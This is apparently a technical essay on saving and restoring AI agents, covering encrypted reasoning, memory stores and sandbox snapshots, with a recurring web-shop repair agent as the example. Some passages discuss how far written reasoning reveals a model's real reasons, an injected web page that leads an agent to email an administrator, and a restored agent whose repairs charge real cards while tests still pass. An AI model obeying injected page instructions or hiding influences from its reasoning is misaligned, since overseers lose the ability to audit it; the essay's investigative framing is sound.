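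| An edit to an earlier tool result | API removes the reasoning after the edit | Error, unless the developer has chosen to drop the affected reasoning |
| Deletion of a whole earlier message | Reasoning stays, if nothing else changed | Same as for an edit |
| A switch to a less capable model | API removes the reasoning | API drops the reasoning, except between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| A restore from an unrelated organization's account | API removes the reasoning | API drops the reasoning without an error |

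OpenAI also removes reasoning if the request identifies a different end user from the original request, or identifies one when the original did not. A field in the response lists what the API removed and why. An operator who doesn't check it may believe she has restored the whole agent.

The check on earlier content applies to all accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies by default only to accounts created since August 31, 2026. Anthropic explains in its help article *Preserved thinking* that it wants to prevent distillation, the unauthorized use of a model's output to train another one. People who do this often alter earlier turns to extract the reasoning. The restriction on accounts is also meant to make a leaked transcript less harmful by preventing other accounts from using it. Reasoning can contain private information that nobody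 would notice when inspecting an encrypted transcript.

These rules affect restores that have nothing to do with distillation. If the company updates the agent's system prompt on Monday night and puts the new version at the top of Tuesday's request, every thinking block in the conversation fails the check. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* guide for developers recommends leaving the original prompt in place and adding the new rule as a later system message. According to the guide, the server also checks the contents of linked images, so a link to "the latest screenshot" can invalidate the reasoning that follows it when the picture changes. Removing a thinking block from the middle of the history invalidates all the later ones, but a harness may remove blocks from the beginning.

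An agent restored without its reasoning can continue, but it isn't in the same state as the agent that was saved. Anthropic warns that dropping the reasoning can significantly increase output tokens, presumably because the model has to redo some of its thinking.

The check also complicates the investigation of the email to the administrator, which compares runs with and without the web page from step 20. If the investigator removes the page after the model has reasoned about it, the later reasoning becomes invalid. The two groups of runs would then differ in both the page and the later reasoning, and she couldn't tell which difference stopped the email. A snapshot taken between the page's arrival and the model's next call avoids this problem, because all the existing reasoning comes before the edit. If no such snapshot exists, she can remove the same reasoning from both groups, but the agent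 she tests will then differ from the original.

### Restorable and readable

An encrypted item can restore an agent that nobody outside the provider can read, while a summary can inform a reader without restoring anything. The definition of a sufficient snapshot makes the difference exact. Write V for the visible input, R for the reasoning the model will read, E for the encrypted item and S for the summary. The server can recover R from E, so with the same weights and settings,

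P(future outputs | V, E, future inputs) = P(future outputs | V, R, future inputs)

for as long as the provider accepts E. No such equation holds for S. Many different pieces of reasoning could lead to the same summary, and they need not lead to the same next command. "Checked where the discount table is used" is a fair summary of the agent's reasoning at step 37, but it omits the decision to leave the table alone.

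Anthropic uses a separate model to write the summaries, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them. If an operator pastes a summary into the restored agent's context in place of the reasoning, the agent reads text that the original never read. The same applies to the progress notes that some Claude models write for users between tool calls. The user sees a summary of the note, but the model gets the full version when the harness returns the block.

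| Saved item | Can the operator read it? | Can it restore the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible transcript | Yes | No |
| Summary of the reasoning | Yes | No |
| Encrypted reasoning | No | Yes, while the provider accepts it |
| Reasoning tokens from a model on the operator's own server | Yes | Yes |

The encrypted item is useless without the provider's keys and a model that can read it. OpenAI's reasoning items work only within one model family, so those from GPT-5.5 have no effect on GPT-5.6. Anthropic's newer models can read the reasoning of many older ones, but older models usually can't read the reasoning of newer ones. A company that keeps encrypted snapshots for years could therefore find them unusable. If it plans to audit old jobs, it should also request summaries when the jobs run, because both providers omit them by default.

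OpenAI has extended the same design to compaction. The server produces an encrypted compaction item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", which OpenAI describes as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. In the original example, the summary was plain text, so anyone could see that the note about the payment test was missing. The operator can restore the agent from the encrypted item, but she can't read it to check whether the user's constraints survived, and in earlier experiments, summaries often lost them. She would have to ask the restored agent or test its behavior.

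The compaction item doesn't contain everything either. If the server compacts automatically, the item includes tools that the developer added during the conversation, but not those defined in the request itself. If the developer triggers compaction explicitly, it includes neither. In both cases, changes to the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks, have to follow in a separate item. OpenAI's server adds that item when compaction is automatic, but the harness must add it when compaction is explicit. OpenAI also warns that on models from 6.2 onward, custom compaction instructions can lead the API to drop later reasoning.

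### Testing the effect of unreadable reasoning

An operator can test whether encrypted reasoning matters without reading it, by restoring the agent repeatedly with and without its reasoning items and comparing how often it takes a particular action, such as deleting the discount table. Anthropic's guide describes stripping every thinking block to recover from an error, and the same procedure produces the copy without reasoning. On OpenAI models that support both current-turn and all-turn reasoning, switching between the two settings gives a similar comparison for reasoning from earlier turns.

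If the deletion rate rises from 4% to 20% when the reasoning is removed, a snapshot of only the visible transcript isn't faithful. We can't tell from the trial which thought kept the agent from deleting the table. The trial may also understate how much the reasoning contributed, because an agent restored without it can reason again and may reach the same conclusion.

The operator has to confirm that the server accepted the full snapshot's reasoning items. If she runs the trial from an unlinked account on Fable 5.2, the API drops the reasoning from both groups without an error, and she will find no difference between them.

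### A complete input and an incomplete explanation

Now suppose the company runs an open-weight model on its own server and saves every token, including the reasoning. If the model is an ordinary transformer, the snapshot doesn't need the activations or the key–value cache, because the server can recompute both from the tokens and weights.

The saved text still doesn't fully explain why the model produced its output. It records the model's input and output, but not the arithmetic on long lists of numbers that connects them. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country where Kyoto is may immediately answer "yen". The text is the same whether the model identified the country as Japan along the way or had learned a direct link between Kyoto and the yen.

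Researchers can try to distinguish such cases by changing the activations. They record a model's activations while it reads about a Danish city, substitute the part that seems to represent the country into the run about Kyoto, and let the calculation continue. If the answer changes from "yen" to "krone", the model was using an intermediate value that it never wrote down. If the answer stays the same, that is weaker evidence, because the researchers may have picked the wrong activations. The experiment requires the weights, so a customer who can only send requests to a provider can't run it.

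Written reasoning can be incomplete in the same way. The model generates it token by token from the same kind of calculation, and nothing in that calculation ensures that the reasoning mentions everything that affects the answer. To look for omissions, a researcher can ask a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors option B. She then counts how often the model's reasoning mentions the professor on questions where it switched to B when given the hint.

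In an invented example, a model answers 200 questions with and without a hint. It switches to the hinted answer on 40 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 14 of those, or 35%. With only 40 cases, the 95% interval is wide, from about 20% to 50%. Some switches would have happened anyway, because the model samples its tokens at random. If it switches to the hinted answer on 5 of the 200 questions when asked twice without a hint, the hint caused only about 35 of the 40 switches. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in none of the chance switches, the corrected rate is 14 out of 35, or 40%.

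The result also depends on what the researcher can read. If a provider returns only summaries, either the model or the summarizer could have left out the hint. Even if the hint is mentioned, that doesn't prove it influenced the answer, since the model could discuss the professor's opinion and then choose B for some other reason. The researcher can tell that the hint mattered by comparing the two versions of the question, and can use the text only to check whether the model acknowledged it.

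### How much reasoning text is worth as evidence

Despite these omissions, the text should matter on hard problems because of how transformers are built. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each can use only the results of the one before, so GPT-2-small can perform at most 12 layers of calculation in sequence between reading its context and producing a token. When a problem needs a longer chain of dependent steps, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them back. Those tokens become part of the calculation, so changing them should change the answer.

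The argument is weaker for short decisions. Large models have many more layers than GPT-2-small, and a choice such as whether to skip a test may need only a few steps, which the model could complete before producing its next token. Reasoning text is therefore likely to be better evidence of how an agent worked through a long calculation than of why it preferred one simple action to another. Even on a long problem, the text may leave out some considerations.

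Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 documentation treats reasoning text as something the model uses. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude draws on its thinking to produce the final answer, and thinking blocks "capture the step-by-step reasoning that led to the tool requests". OpenAI tells developers to return the reasoning items along with tool results so that the model can continue from where it was. These product instructions support saving the reasoning, but they don't establish that the text includes every reason for an action. Anthropic also says that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the thinking, but they may omit a detail that an investigator needs.

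For the web-shop company, a line of reasoning such as "the page tells me to email the administrator" would be a strong lead, because it points to a page that the investigator can remove in a restore trial. If the reasoning doesn't mention the page, she should run the trial anyway.

### If the model reasoned in vectors

A model could also be built to reason without writing tokens. An ordinary model converts its last layer's output into probabilities, picks a token, and looks up the list of numbers that represents this token at the bottom of the stack. In the alternative design, the model skips the token and feeds the last layer's output, a vector, straight back in as the next input. With x for the tokens so far and z₁, z₂ and so on for the vectors,

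zⱼ₊₁ = F(x, z₁, …, zⱼ)

where the weights determine F. The first vector depends only on the tokens, the second depends on the tokens and the first, and so on up the chain. If the calculation involves no random choices, then the tokens, the weights and the number and position of the vectors are enough to recompute them all. The vectors are in the same position as the key–value cache, and a snapshot may leave them out.

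The saved text isn't always enough to recompute the model's vectors. If the model adds random noise to each vector, the snapshot needs either the vectors or the random numbers. If the harness deletes a web page from the context but keeps the vectors that the model computed from it, the remaining text can't reproduce them. Restoring the snapshot on a model with different weights would also produce different vectors from the same text.

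Rounding is a further problem when a model reasons in vectors instead of tokens. A tiny numerical difference usually doesn't change which token a model picks, so the next step receives exactly the same token representation. A vector carries the difference into the next step, where it may grow. Two servers that produce identical reasoning tokens with an ordinary model could therefore diverge over a chain of several thousand vectors.

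Saving the vectors would take little storage. In a model the size of GPT-2-small, each vector has 768 numbers and takes up about 1.5 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them would need about 15 megabytes, a small fraction of the size of the cache for the same number of positions. Larger models have longer vectors, but these still take up less space than the cache.

If an agent reasoned in vectors instead of text, a snapshot that included the vectors could restore the agent exactly, but an investigator could learn very little from it. Today's encrypted reasoning is text that the provider can decrypt and read. With vectors, even the company that trained the model would need interpretability methods to work out why its agent had left the discount table alone.

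## Memory stores that outlast the conversation

The context window and the reasoning in it normally last for one conversation. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that each session of its hosted agents starts with a fresh context, so by default the agent loses what it worked out in earlier sessions. A memory store can carry information from one session to the next. The stored text affects the model only when it enters the context, so a snapshot has to preserve both the text and the way it is brought into the context.

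### Kinds of memory store

The simplest store is a text file that the harness loads at the start of every conversation. Claude Code loads instruction files that the user writes and notes that the agent writes about things such as build commands and the user's corrections. Anthropic describes both as context, not enforced configuration, so the model can disregard them. The harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the agent's notes. If the note about the payment test is on line 195 and the agent inserts ten lines above it in a later session, the note stays in the file but the harness no longer loads it.

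An agent can use a searchable database far larger than its context window, because each search returns only a few entries. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) compares ten memory systems, most of which use some kind of database. A basic system cuts past conversations into chunks and looks for chunks that share words with the query. Mem0 has a language model rewrite the conversation as short facts and then add, update or delete entries to match. Letta gives the agent tools for searching and editing its memory, so the agent decides when to look something up.

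Agents can also save skills, which are written procedures such as the steps for releasing a new version of the shop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills, which package know-how, from memory in the narrower sense, which carries an agent's state across time. According to *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), the harness puts only each skill's name and description in the context, and the model opens the full text if it judges the skill relevant. A careless edit to the description can therefore keep a skill from loading even if the procedure is unchanged.

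Several agents can share any of these memory stores. Each of Anthropic's hosted stores appears as a folder in the sandbox of every session that uses it, and an operator can give each session full or read-only access. Claude Tag, an assistant for workplace chat, pools what it learns in public channels across the workspace but keeps a separate store for each private channel, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*.

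| Store | How its text reaches the context | What a snapshot needs besides the text |
|---|---|---|
| Startup file | The harness loads it, up to a limit | File name, position of the text, loading rules |
| Searchable database | A search returns the best matches | Index, embedding model, ranking rule, unfinished writes |
| Skill | The model opens it after reading the description | Description, any scripts the procedure uses |
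| Shared store | In any of these ways | The version that was current at the time |

### One note from writing to action

Suppose that the web-shop company replaces its agent's memory file with a searchable database. Omri and colleagues divide the work of such a system into seven stages. The note about the payment test could pass through them like this:

1. Ingestion: at step 9, the system receives the exchange in which the agent wrote "payment test is flaky, skip it if it blocks the build".
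2. Construction: a language model turns the note into two short facts, "The payment test is flaky" and "Skip the payment test". It drops the condition about the build.
3. Storage: the system saves each fact with its embedding, a list of numbers. An embedding model computes these lists so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. Retrieval: a week later, in a new conversation, the agent searches for "checkout build failing". The system returns the five entries whose embeddings are closest to that of the query.
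5. Prompt assembly: the harness adds the five entries to the context.
6. Generation: the model reads "Skip the payment test" and outputs a command that switches the test off.
7. Maintenance: overnight, the system merges similar entries and deletes old ones.

If the company had restored the agent with an empty database, the model would have had no reason to skip the test. If it had rebuilt the database from the old conversations, the language model might have kept the condition this time, and the agent might have skipped the test only when the test blocked the build.

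A snapshot can also be taken before a note is finished. Omri and colleagues point out that when memory construction is slower than the arrival of new sessions, the system must either delay queries until it catches up or answer them from outdated memory. A snapshot taken during that time has to include the exchanges still waiting to be processed, or their contents will never reach the database.

### How much stored records change later work

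Han and colleagues ask whether a memory system only recalls information or also causes the agent to do better later. Zhang and colleagues measured this by giving a coding agent 99 programming tasks from 12 projects, along with records of 300 related earlier tasks. Every condition used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and only the memory system differed.

Without the records, the agent solved 44 of the 99 tasks. With Memorix, the researchers' own system, it solved 64, an increase of 20 percentage points. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about 7 to 34 points for the increase, so the records almost certainly helped. With the three other memory systems, the agent solved between 50 and 59 tasks. Memorix's five-task lead over the best of them could easily be chance.

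The benchmark pairs each new task with a related earlier one, so the records were more useful than an average project's. The experiment measures the records' combined effect. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a single file, using nine coding rules with four runs for each. In the coding harness Aider, the model followed three of the rules only when Aider delivered the file, and then in every run. It followed another rule in all four runs without seeing it, so obedience alone isn't evidence that an agent has read its instructions.

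Stored text can also hurt performance. On 45 tasks with the Torch programming library, the model passed 71% without documentation, 76% with documentation for the right version, and 38% with documentation for other versions. Restoring a project with the wrong version of its reference notes could therefore be worse than restoring it with no notes.

### Why the stored text may not be enough

What a search returns depends on much more than the stored text:

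retrieved text = R(query, entries, index, embedding model, ranking rule, time)

Copying the entries preserves only one of these six. The agent writes the query itself, and because the model samples tokens at random, a restored agent may search for "payment test timeout" where the original searched for "checkout build failing". The index matters because large databases often use approximate search, which is faster but can miss the closest match, and a rebuilt index may miss different entries. Embeddings from different models aren't comparable, so if the provider retires the embedding model, the operator has to recompute every embedding with another model. The results may then be in a different order.

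Time affects the ranking when the rule favors recent entries. In an invented example, an entry's score is its similarity to the query plus a recency bonus that starts at 0.20 and halves every seven days. On the day of the snapshot, "Skip the payment test" is new and has a similarity of 0.70, while "Run every test before a release" is two weeks old and has a similarity of 0.78.

| Entry | Score on the day of the snapshot | Score four weeks later |
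|---|---|---|
| Skip the payment test | 0.70 + 0.20 = 0.90 | 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71 |
| Run every test before a release | 0.78 + 0.05 = 0.83 | 0.78 + 0.00 = 0.78 |

If the system returns only the top entry, an agent restored after four weeks reads the same database and gets the opposite instruction. The operator has to run the search with the original date to reproduce the original ranking.

Searches often miss relevant entries. Zhang and colleagues took past records that were each relevant to several later tasks and checked whether the first search in each task found them. Coverage was 58% for Mem0, 63% for OpenViking and 79% for MemOS. Some tasks never received the relevant record, although it was in the database throughout.

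Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, traced such misses to the way agents read their memory. Their agents had to recall five facts that had left the context window. Four models from the GPT-5 family recalled none of them without a memory store and between 3.6 and 4.8 on average with one. The agents saved as many as 17 items but searched only once per run, and that search returned eight items, so duplicates took the place of some of the facts. When a filter stopped the agents from saving duplicates, average recall rose to between 4.8 and 5.0. An operator who restored every item but cut the number of search results from eight to five would probably get an agent that recalls fewer facts.

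The speed of the store can also affect an agent's behavior. Khan and Lipizzi gave agents a fixed amount of time in each turn for memory lookups, which the agents used to avoid repeating earlier actions. The agents repeated none of 12 actions when the store was in the same process, but an average of 7.2 when it had a delay of 110 milliseconds, a typical round trip to a remote database. The delay left them no time for any lookup. The effect would be smaller for most agents because their time limits are less strict, but moving a database to a slower server during a restore could cause similar repetition.

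Startup files load without a search, but whether a given file loads depends on the harness. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Code loaded a rule file named CLAUDE.md but ignored the same file when they renamed it AGENTS.md. Claude Code followed three of the nine rules in all four runs under the original name and in none under the new one.

### Saving the retrieval system or its results

An operator can save the whole retrieval system: the entries, the index, the ranking code and its settings, any unfinished writes, and the embedding model or at least its exact version. The restored agent can then make new searches and get the results the original would have got. A resumed agent needs this because nobody can predict its queries.

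Saving the finished database is better than planning to rebuild it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MemOS took 84.5 hours and $973 in model fees to process the 300 past records, largely because a language model generated so much text. A rebuild would take about as much time and money, and could produce different entries. The finished database took up 11.8 gibibytes, most of it index and other supporting data.

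The alternative is to record the text that each search returned. This takes little storage and shows exactly what the agent read before it switched off the test, even if someone has since changed the database. With Anthropic's stores, the agent reads its memory using ordinary file tools, so the session's log of tool calls already contains these results. But if the restored agent makes a query that the original agent didn't, the record has no result to return. The record also doesn't show why a search missed something. To find out why the agent never saw "Run every test before a release", the company needs the query, the rankings and the entries that the search didn't return.

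Memorix avoids some of this by selecting the files in advance. It identifies each version of a file by a hash, a short code computed from the contents, and combines the chosen versions in a folder with its own identifier. The agent reads the folder with ordinary file tools. The run's log can record the folder's identifier, and the operator restores the memory by pointing the project at the same folder again. There is no ranking to reproduce, but the agent still chooses which files to open. Zhang and colleagues consider the method less suitable when the relevant material keeps changing, as in open-ended searches across many projects.

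### When the agent and its memory return to different times

Many restore tools don't cover long-term memory. Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* describes a feature of its agent development kit that returns one session to an earlier request but leaves data belonging to the user or the whole application unchanged. IQ AI, which maintains a TypeScript version of the kit, warns that entries in memory services remain after a rewind. But CrewAI, another agent framework, includes the agents' memory in its checkpoints, according to Wu, Li and colleagues.

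Suppose the web-shop agent's memory is on a separate server. At step 44, the agent copies the shipping rates from an old settings file to a new one. At step 45, it saves the note "shipping rates moved, old file can go". The company then finds a mistake in the agent's other edits and restores the context and the files to step 40, which removes the new settings file. The memory server still has the note, which is now false. The restored agent reads it and deletes the old file, which is now the only copy of the rates.

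The company could tell the restored agent to ignore anything it learned after step 40. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared such an instruction with a rollback. Agents read long conversations to the end, were asked to go back to an earlier point, and then answered questions about the situation at that point. Agents that had the full history and an instruction to disregard the later part scored 14 to 21 out of 100. When ChronoMem restored the earlier memory, they scored 31 to 39. The three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so current models are probably better at following the instruction, but removing the later notes is still safer.

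ChronoMem snapshots the entire memory after every write. Users can ask for a rollback in ordinary language, but ChronoMem chose exactly the right version only about 20% of the time on the test conversations, so an operator should specify the version's identifier. ChronoMem restores the entries first, then updates any separate search index on a "best-effort" basis. If that update fails, a search could still return entries that the rollback removed.

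The opposite mistake is to reset the memory and leave the context alone. Suppose the user tells the agent at step 36 not to change how the shop calculates tax. The agent saves the details in its memory and writes in the conversation, "The tax rules are in my notes." At step 40, the company suspects that someone has tampered with the memory and resets it to last week's version. The context now refers to a note that no longer exists. If the agent looks for the note, it may notice the problem and ask the user. If it compacts its context first, the summary may include only the statement that the tax rules are in the notes, and the details will be gone from both the memory and the context.

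A reset also doesn't remove notes that the agent has already read. If the company deletes "Skip the payment test" after a search has returned it, the sentence stays in the context until compaction, and perhaps in the summary afterward. The agent could also save it again. To remove a bad note completely, the company has to find every context and summary the note reached.

Restoring a memory store may also require repairing what the agent did because of a stored note. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) distinguishes between reverting a stored fact, compensating for a partly completed task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. It finds that rollback is the least developed memory operation.

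### Stores that several agents share

Suppose a second agent, which maintains the shop's product catalogue, uses the same database. The company saves the repair agent on Monday. On Tuesday, the catalogue agent adds forty entries about failed builds. On Wednesday, the company restores the repair agent, which again searches for "checkout build failing" and gets the top five results. "Skip the payment test" ranked third on Monday but now ranks eighth, so the agent doesn't see it, although nobody has edited or deleted it.

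Whether the company should also restore the database depends on why it is restoring the agent. If the repair agent's machine crashed and the company wants the agent to continue, the current database is the better choice. If the agent had kept running until Wednesday, it would have seen the new entries too, so they belong to its future inputs. If the company wants to know why the agent skipped the test on Monday, it needs Monday's database.

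The company can give the restored repair agent a private copy of Monday's database and leave the shared one running for everyone else. It shouldn't reset the shared database to Monday's version, because that would delete the forty entries and leave the catalogue agent's context referring to notes that no longer exist.

Anthropic's stores save a new version of a file with each change and record which session made it, but Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days. No command restores an earlier version, so the operator has to retrieve the old text and write it back. Returning a whole store to an earlier state means finding the right version of every file and removing the files agents have added since. To prevent two writers from overwriting each other, an update can include a hash of the text the writer last read, and the server rejects the update if the stored text has changed. The check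 applies to one file at a time, so it won't detect that another agent has added a separate file with contradictory instructions.

When customers run Anthropic's agents on their own machines, each sandbox holds a copy of the shared memory store, and a program keeps that copy in sync with the original. A snapshot of the sandbox therefore contains an old copy of the store. Before restoring the snapshot, the operator should find out whether the old copy will overwrite the newer store or be overwritten by it.

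Memorix is a closer match for the private copy. It never overwrites a file version, and each project has its own pointer to the folder its agents read. Moving one project's pointer back to Monday's folder doesn't affect the other projects. But Zhang and colleagues tested it on a single machine and only propose a way to share it across a team. Su and colleagues also haven't tested ChronoMem with many agents writing at once.

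### When a workspace file counts as memory

An agent can use the same tools on its notes and on the project's files, so neither format nor location separates memory from the rest of the workspace. Zhang and colleagues use "memory" for all persistent material that an agent reads from its environment, including documentation. A similar definition is that a file counts as memory if reading it affects the agent's later behavior.

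This works well for clear cases. If the agent leaves its note about the payment test in the project folder as todo.txt, that file is memory, whatever its name. An installed library that determines whether the test passes isn't memory if the agent never opens it, but the snapshot still needs it because it affects the agent through the programs that use it.

The source code of the checkout page is harder to classify. The agent has to read the code to repair it, so the code would count as memory, along with almost every other text file in the project. That seems too broad, but it is partly right, because code can be a record of progress as well as the product. Salle and colleagues attributed their agents' resistance to compaction to the files the agents had written, which let them see how far they had got.

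Part of a file can be memory while the rest is program. For example, the agent might put its note in the test file, as a comment above the payment test. Removing the comment doesn't change how the test runs, so if the agent skips the test less often without it in a restore trial, the difference must come from the agent reading the comment.

"Depends" has to cover what the agent might do as well as what it did in one run. Some harnesses load a rule file in a subfolder only when the agent opens something in that folder. If the agent never did so during a trial, the rule file would have no effect, but it could still determine the agent's next action a day later.

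The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed a stricter standard for when an outside record belongs to someone's mind. In their example, a man named Otto relies on a notebook to remember things. They count the notebook as part of his memory because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts it. Khan and Lipizzi apply these criteria to agents and conclude that their own agents' stores fell short, since the agents searched them only once per run. Critics of Clark and Chalmers object that relying closely on something doesn't make it part of the thinking. An operator doesn't need to settle this debate, because a note that the agent reads once in a thousand steps can still lead it to switch off the payment test.

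She does have to decide which files to restore together. Zhou and colleagues regard the boundary between agent and environment as a design choice, and she has to make that choice when she restores. If she treats todo.txt as part of the project, undoing the agent's edits may also remove the agent's notes. If she treats it as memory, she can keep the notes while rolling back the project, but some of them may become false. She has no such choice with the comment in the test file, because restoring the file also restores whatever the comment said at the time.

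## The sandbox: files, running processes and services

The sandbox contains the agent's notes, the project's files, installed software, running programs and the data those programs hold in memory. A shell command can change any of these, and each of the usual ways of saving a sandbox misses some of them.

### What a shell command can change

Suppose the web-shop agent sets up its background server at step 15 with three commands. It installs a library that generates test card numbers, sets the environment variable PAYMENT_MODE to "test", and starts the server, which connects to a database on another machine. Environment variables are named settings that a program receives from the program that starts it. This one stops the server from charging real cards.

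The library is stored as files on disk, but the environment variable exists only in memory. The shell has one copy, and the server got its own when it started. The server's memory also holds the page templates it has loaded and a test customer's shopping cart. Only one end of the database connection is in the sandbox.

| What the command changed | File snapshot | Process dump | Image of the whole virtual machine |
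|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Yes | No | Yes |
| Installed packages | Yes, if it covers their folder | No | Yes |
| Environment variables | Only if a file also contains them | Yes | Yes |
| Background processes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open connections | No | The sandbox's end | The sandbox's end |
| Contents of RAM | No | Only for the processes in the dump | Yes |

### Saving files, processes and whole machines

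Wu, Chang and colleagues built Crab, their system for saving sandboxes, on two existing tools. For files, they use ZFS, a copy-on-write file system. When a program changes a file, ZFS writes the new data to unused space and leaves the old data in place. A snapshot only has to record which pieces of data made up the files at that moment, so it is quick even if the files are large. In their tests, no file snapshot took more than 22 milliseconds.

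They save processes with CRIU, a Linux program that stops a process, writes its memory and list of open files to disk, and can later rebuild the process from that record. Each dump to disk takes longer when the processes use a lot of memory or when many dumps run at once. Sixteen simultaneous dumps of 128 megabytes each took 1.3 seconds, and 64 dumps of 1 gigabyte each took 47 seconds.

CRIU can save time by writing only the parts of memory that have changed since the last dump. But the first dump after a restore has to be full, because Linux marks all of the rebuilt process's memory as changed. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent save-and-rollback system that avoids this full dump by clearing the marks just before the rebuilt process resumes.

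A virtual machine is a simulated computer, so an image of its memory and disk includes all its processes and the operating system they run on. The operator doesn't need to know what the agent changed. But the machine usually has to pause while the host saves its memory. Wu, Chang and colleagues put the delay at more than 4 seconds for E2B, a cloud sandbox provider.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, reduced these costs by saving only what changes between snapshots. They studied searches in which an agent tries several ways to repair a program and often returns to an earlier attempt. On average, a step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox works as follows:

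1. The process that carries out the agent's commands finishes one and waits for the model's next reply.
2. The process makes a copy of itself using fork, a standard Linux operation. The two share the same memory until one of them changes it, so there is little to copy. DeltaBox freezes the copy.
3. DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and adds an empty layer on top, which receives all later changes.
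4. CRIU writes the process to disk in the background, in case the frozen copy is lost.
5. To restore the snapshot, DeltaBox switches back to the old file layers and forks the frozen copy.

Dong and colleagues compared mean times on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real code-repair problems. CubeSandbox, like E2B, saves whole virtual machines. The E2B time is shorter than the earlier figure partly because Dong and colleagues used a version that saves only changes.

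| Method | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and rerun earlier commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Copy the files and dump processes with CRIU | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |

DeltaBox is faster partly because it doesn't save the operating system's kernel or any files outside the folder it manages, so a package that the agent installs elsewhere remains after a rollback. The times in the table are also for a single-threaded process. If other threads or child processes are running, such as the web-shop agent's server, DeltaBox has to restore them from the CRIU record, which is slower.

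Whichever tools the operator uses, files and processes have to return to the same moment. Suppose the agent changes the checkout template at step 43, and the server loads the new version. The company then restores the files to step 40 but leaves the server running. The server still has the later template in memory, so the agent would be testing a page built from a template that is no longer on disk. To prevent such mismatches, Planarian freezes all the processes in the sandbox while it saves them and the files.

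### What an agent needs after a crash

Wu, Chang and colleagues interrupted 50 Terminal-Bench tasks once each, and their results show how much each part of the sandbox contributes. The agent ran on the iFlow-ROME model, and they tested each recovery method with both the model's recorded outputs and the live model.

| Recovery method | Tasks solved with recorded outputs | Tasks solved with a live model |
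|---|---|---|
| Chat history only | 6% | 28% |
| Chat history and files | 48% | 34% |
| Start over | 100% | 100% |

Starting over solved every task, but in the replays the median run took 1.81 times as long as one without a failure, and with the live model it took 1.55 times as long.

Restoring the files as well as the chat history raised the success rate by 42 percentage points in the replays, but by only 6 points with the live model. Treating the two groups as independent gives a 95% interval of about −12 to +24 points for the live-model difference, so a company that tested only with a live model might have concluded that it didn't need to save the files.

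The main evaluation used 100 solvable tasks for each of three setups, again with one crash per task, and replayed recorded outputs throughout.

| Agent and tasks | Chat history only | Chat history and files | Crab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Terminal-Bench | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| iFlow-cli on Terminal-Bench | 8% | 42% | 100% |
| SWE-agent on SWE-bench | 9% | 100% | 100% |

The chat history and files were enough for SWE-bench because agents there rarely leave programs running, and scoring is based on the final change to the code. Terminal-Bench runs its tests in the sandbox itself, and its tasks often depend on background processes. A method that worked for code repair may therefore not work for an agent that manages servers.

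### When the agent repairs its own sandbox

A replay runs the recorded commands whatever their results, so it fails if one of them needs something that is missing. A live model can read the error message and respond. This is probably why, when only the chat history survived, the success rate rose from 6% to 28%, since the agent could recreate some of its lost files.

When the files survived too, the live model did worse than the replay, at 34% against 48%. Wu, Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent detected missing state and tried to correct it, which made the run diverge further from the original. With 50 tasks in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

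In either case, the live results depend on both what the snapshot contains and how good the agent is at repairs. A more capable model might solve every task from the chat history alone, even though the snapshot would be no more complete.

Suppose the company restores the web-shop agent's context and files but not its processes. The agent requests the checkout page, gets a "connection refused" error and restarts the server. The PAYMENT_MODE setting was lost with the old shell, so the new server runs without it and the agent's test purchases charge real cards. The agent still finishes the repair and all the tests pass, so the company wrongly concludes that its snapshot was good enough.

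The repairs can also distort a safety test. A restored agent may reinstall packages, stop processes that occupy the port it wants, or search other folders for missing files. A reviewer counting risky commands would include these, although the uninterrupted agent had no reason to run them.

Sometimes the agent doesn't notice that anything is wrong. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate desktop programs by mouse and keyboard. One agent had to change a document's font. In the restored state, a terminal window covered the screen and the font menu was no longer visible, but the agent scrolled down to look for Times New Roman as if the menu were still open.

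Guo and colleagues address this by telling the agent about the rollback. Planarian supplies a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts, and the harness adds both to the context. The agent is then less likely to rely on files that no longer exist or to repeat a mistake. But the original agent never read this notice, so a restore trial has to give the same notice to both groups or to neither.

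An agent's attempts to undo its own actions are a poor substitute for a snapshot. Bang and colleagues moved agents off course and tested whether they could return to the earlier state. Without instructions to return, the agents rarely tried, and the strongest open-source model succeeded less than 1% of the time. Explicit instructions raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the best agents often failed.

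In one Terminal-Bench run, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 spent 17 of its 52 steps undoing its own mistakes, including about three minutes on a partial cleanup in which one process failed to stop. Wu, Chang and colleagues estimate that a rollback command would have shortened the run from 434 to 307 seconds.

Bang and colleagues also propose a stricter test of a restore than whether a live agent finishes the task. They replay the original agent's remaining actions from the recovered state, and require that the actions complete the task and that the recovered screen matches the original. The replay can reveal changes that a screenshot wouldn't show, such as an edited configuration file. They use only action sequences that succeeded every time they were repeatedly replayed, so a failure is more likely to come from the recovered state than from chance.

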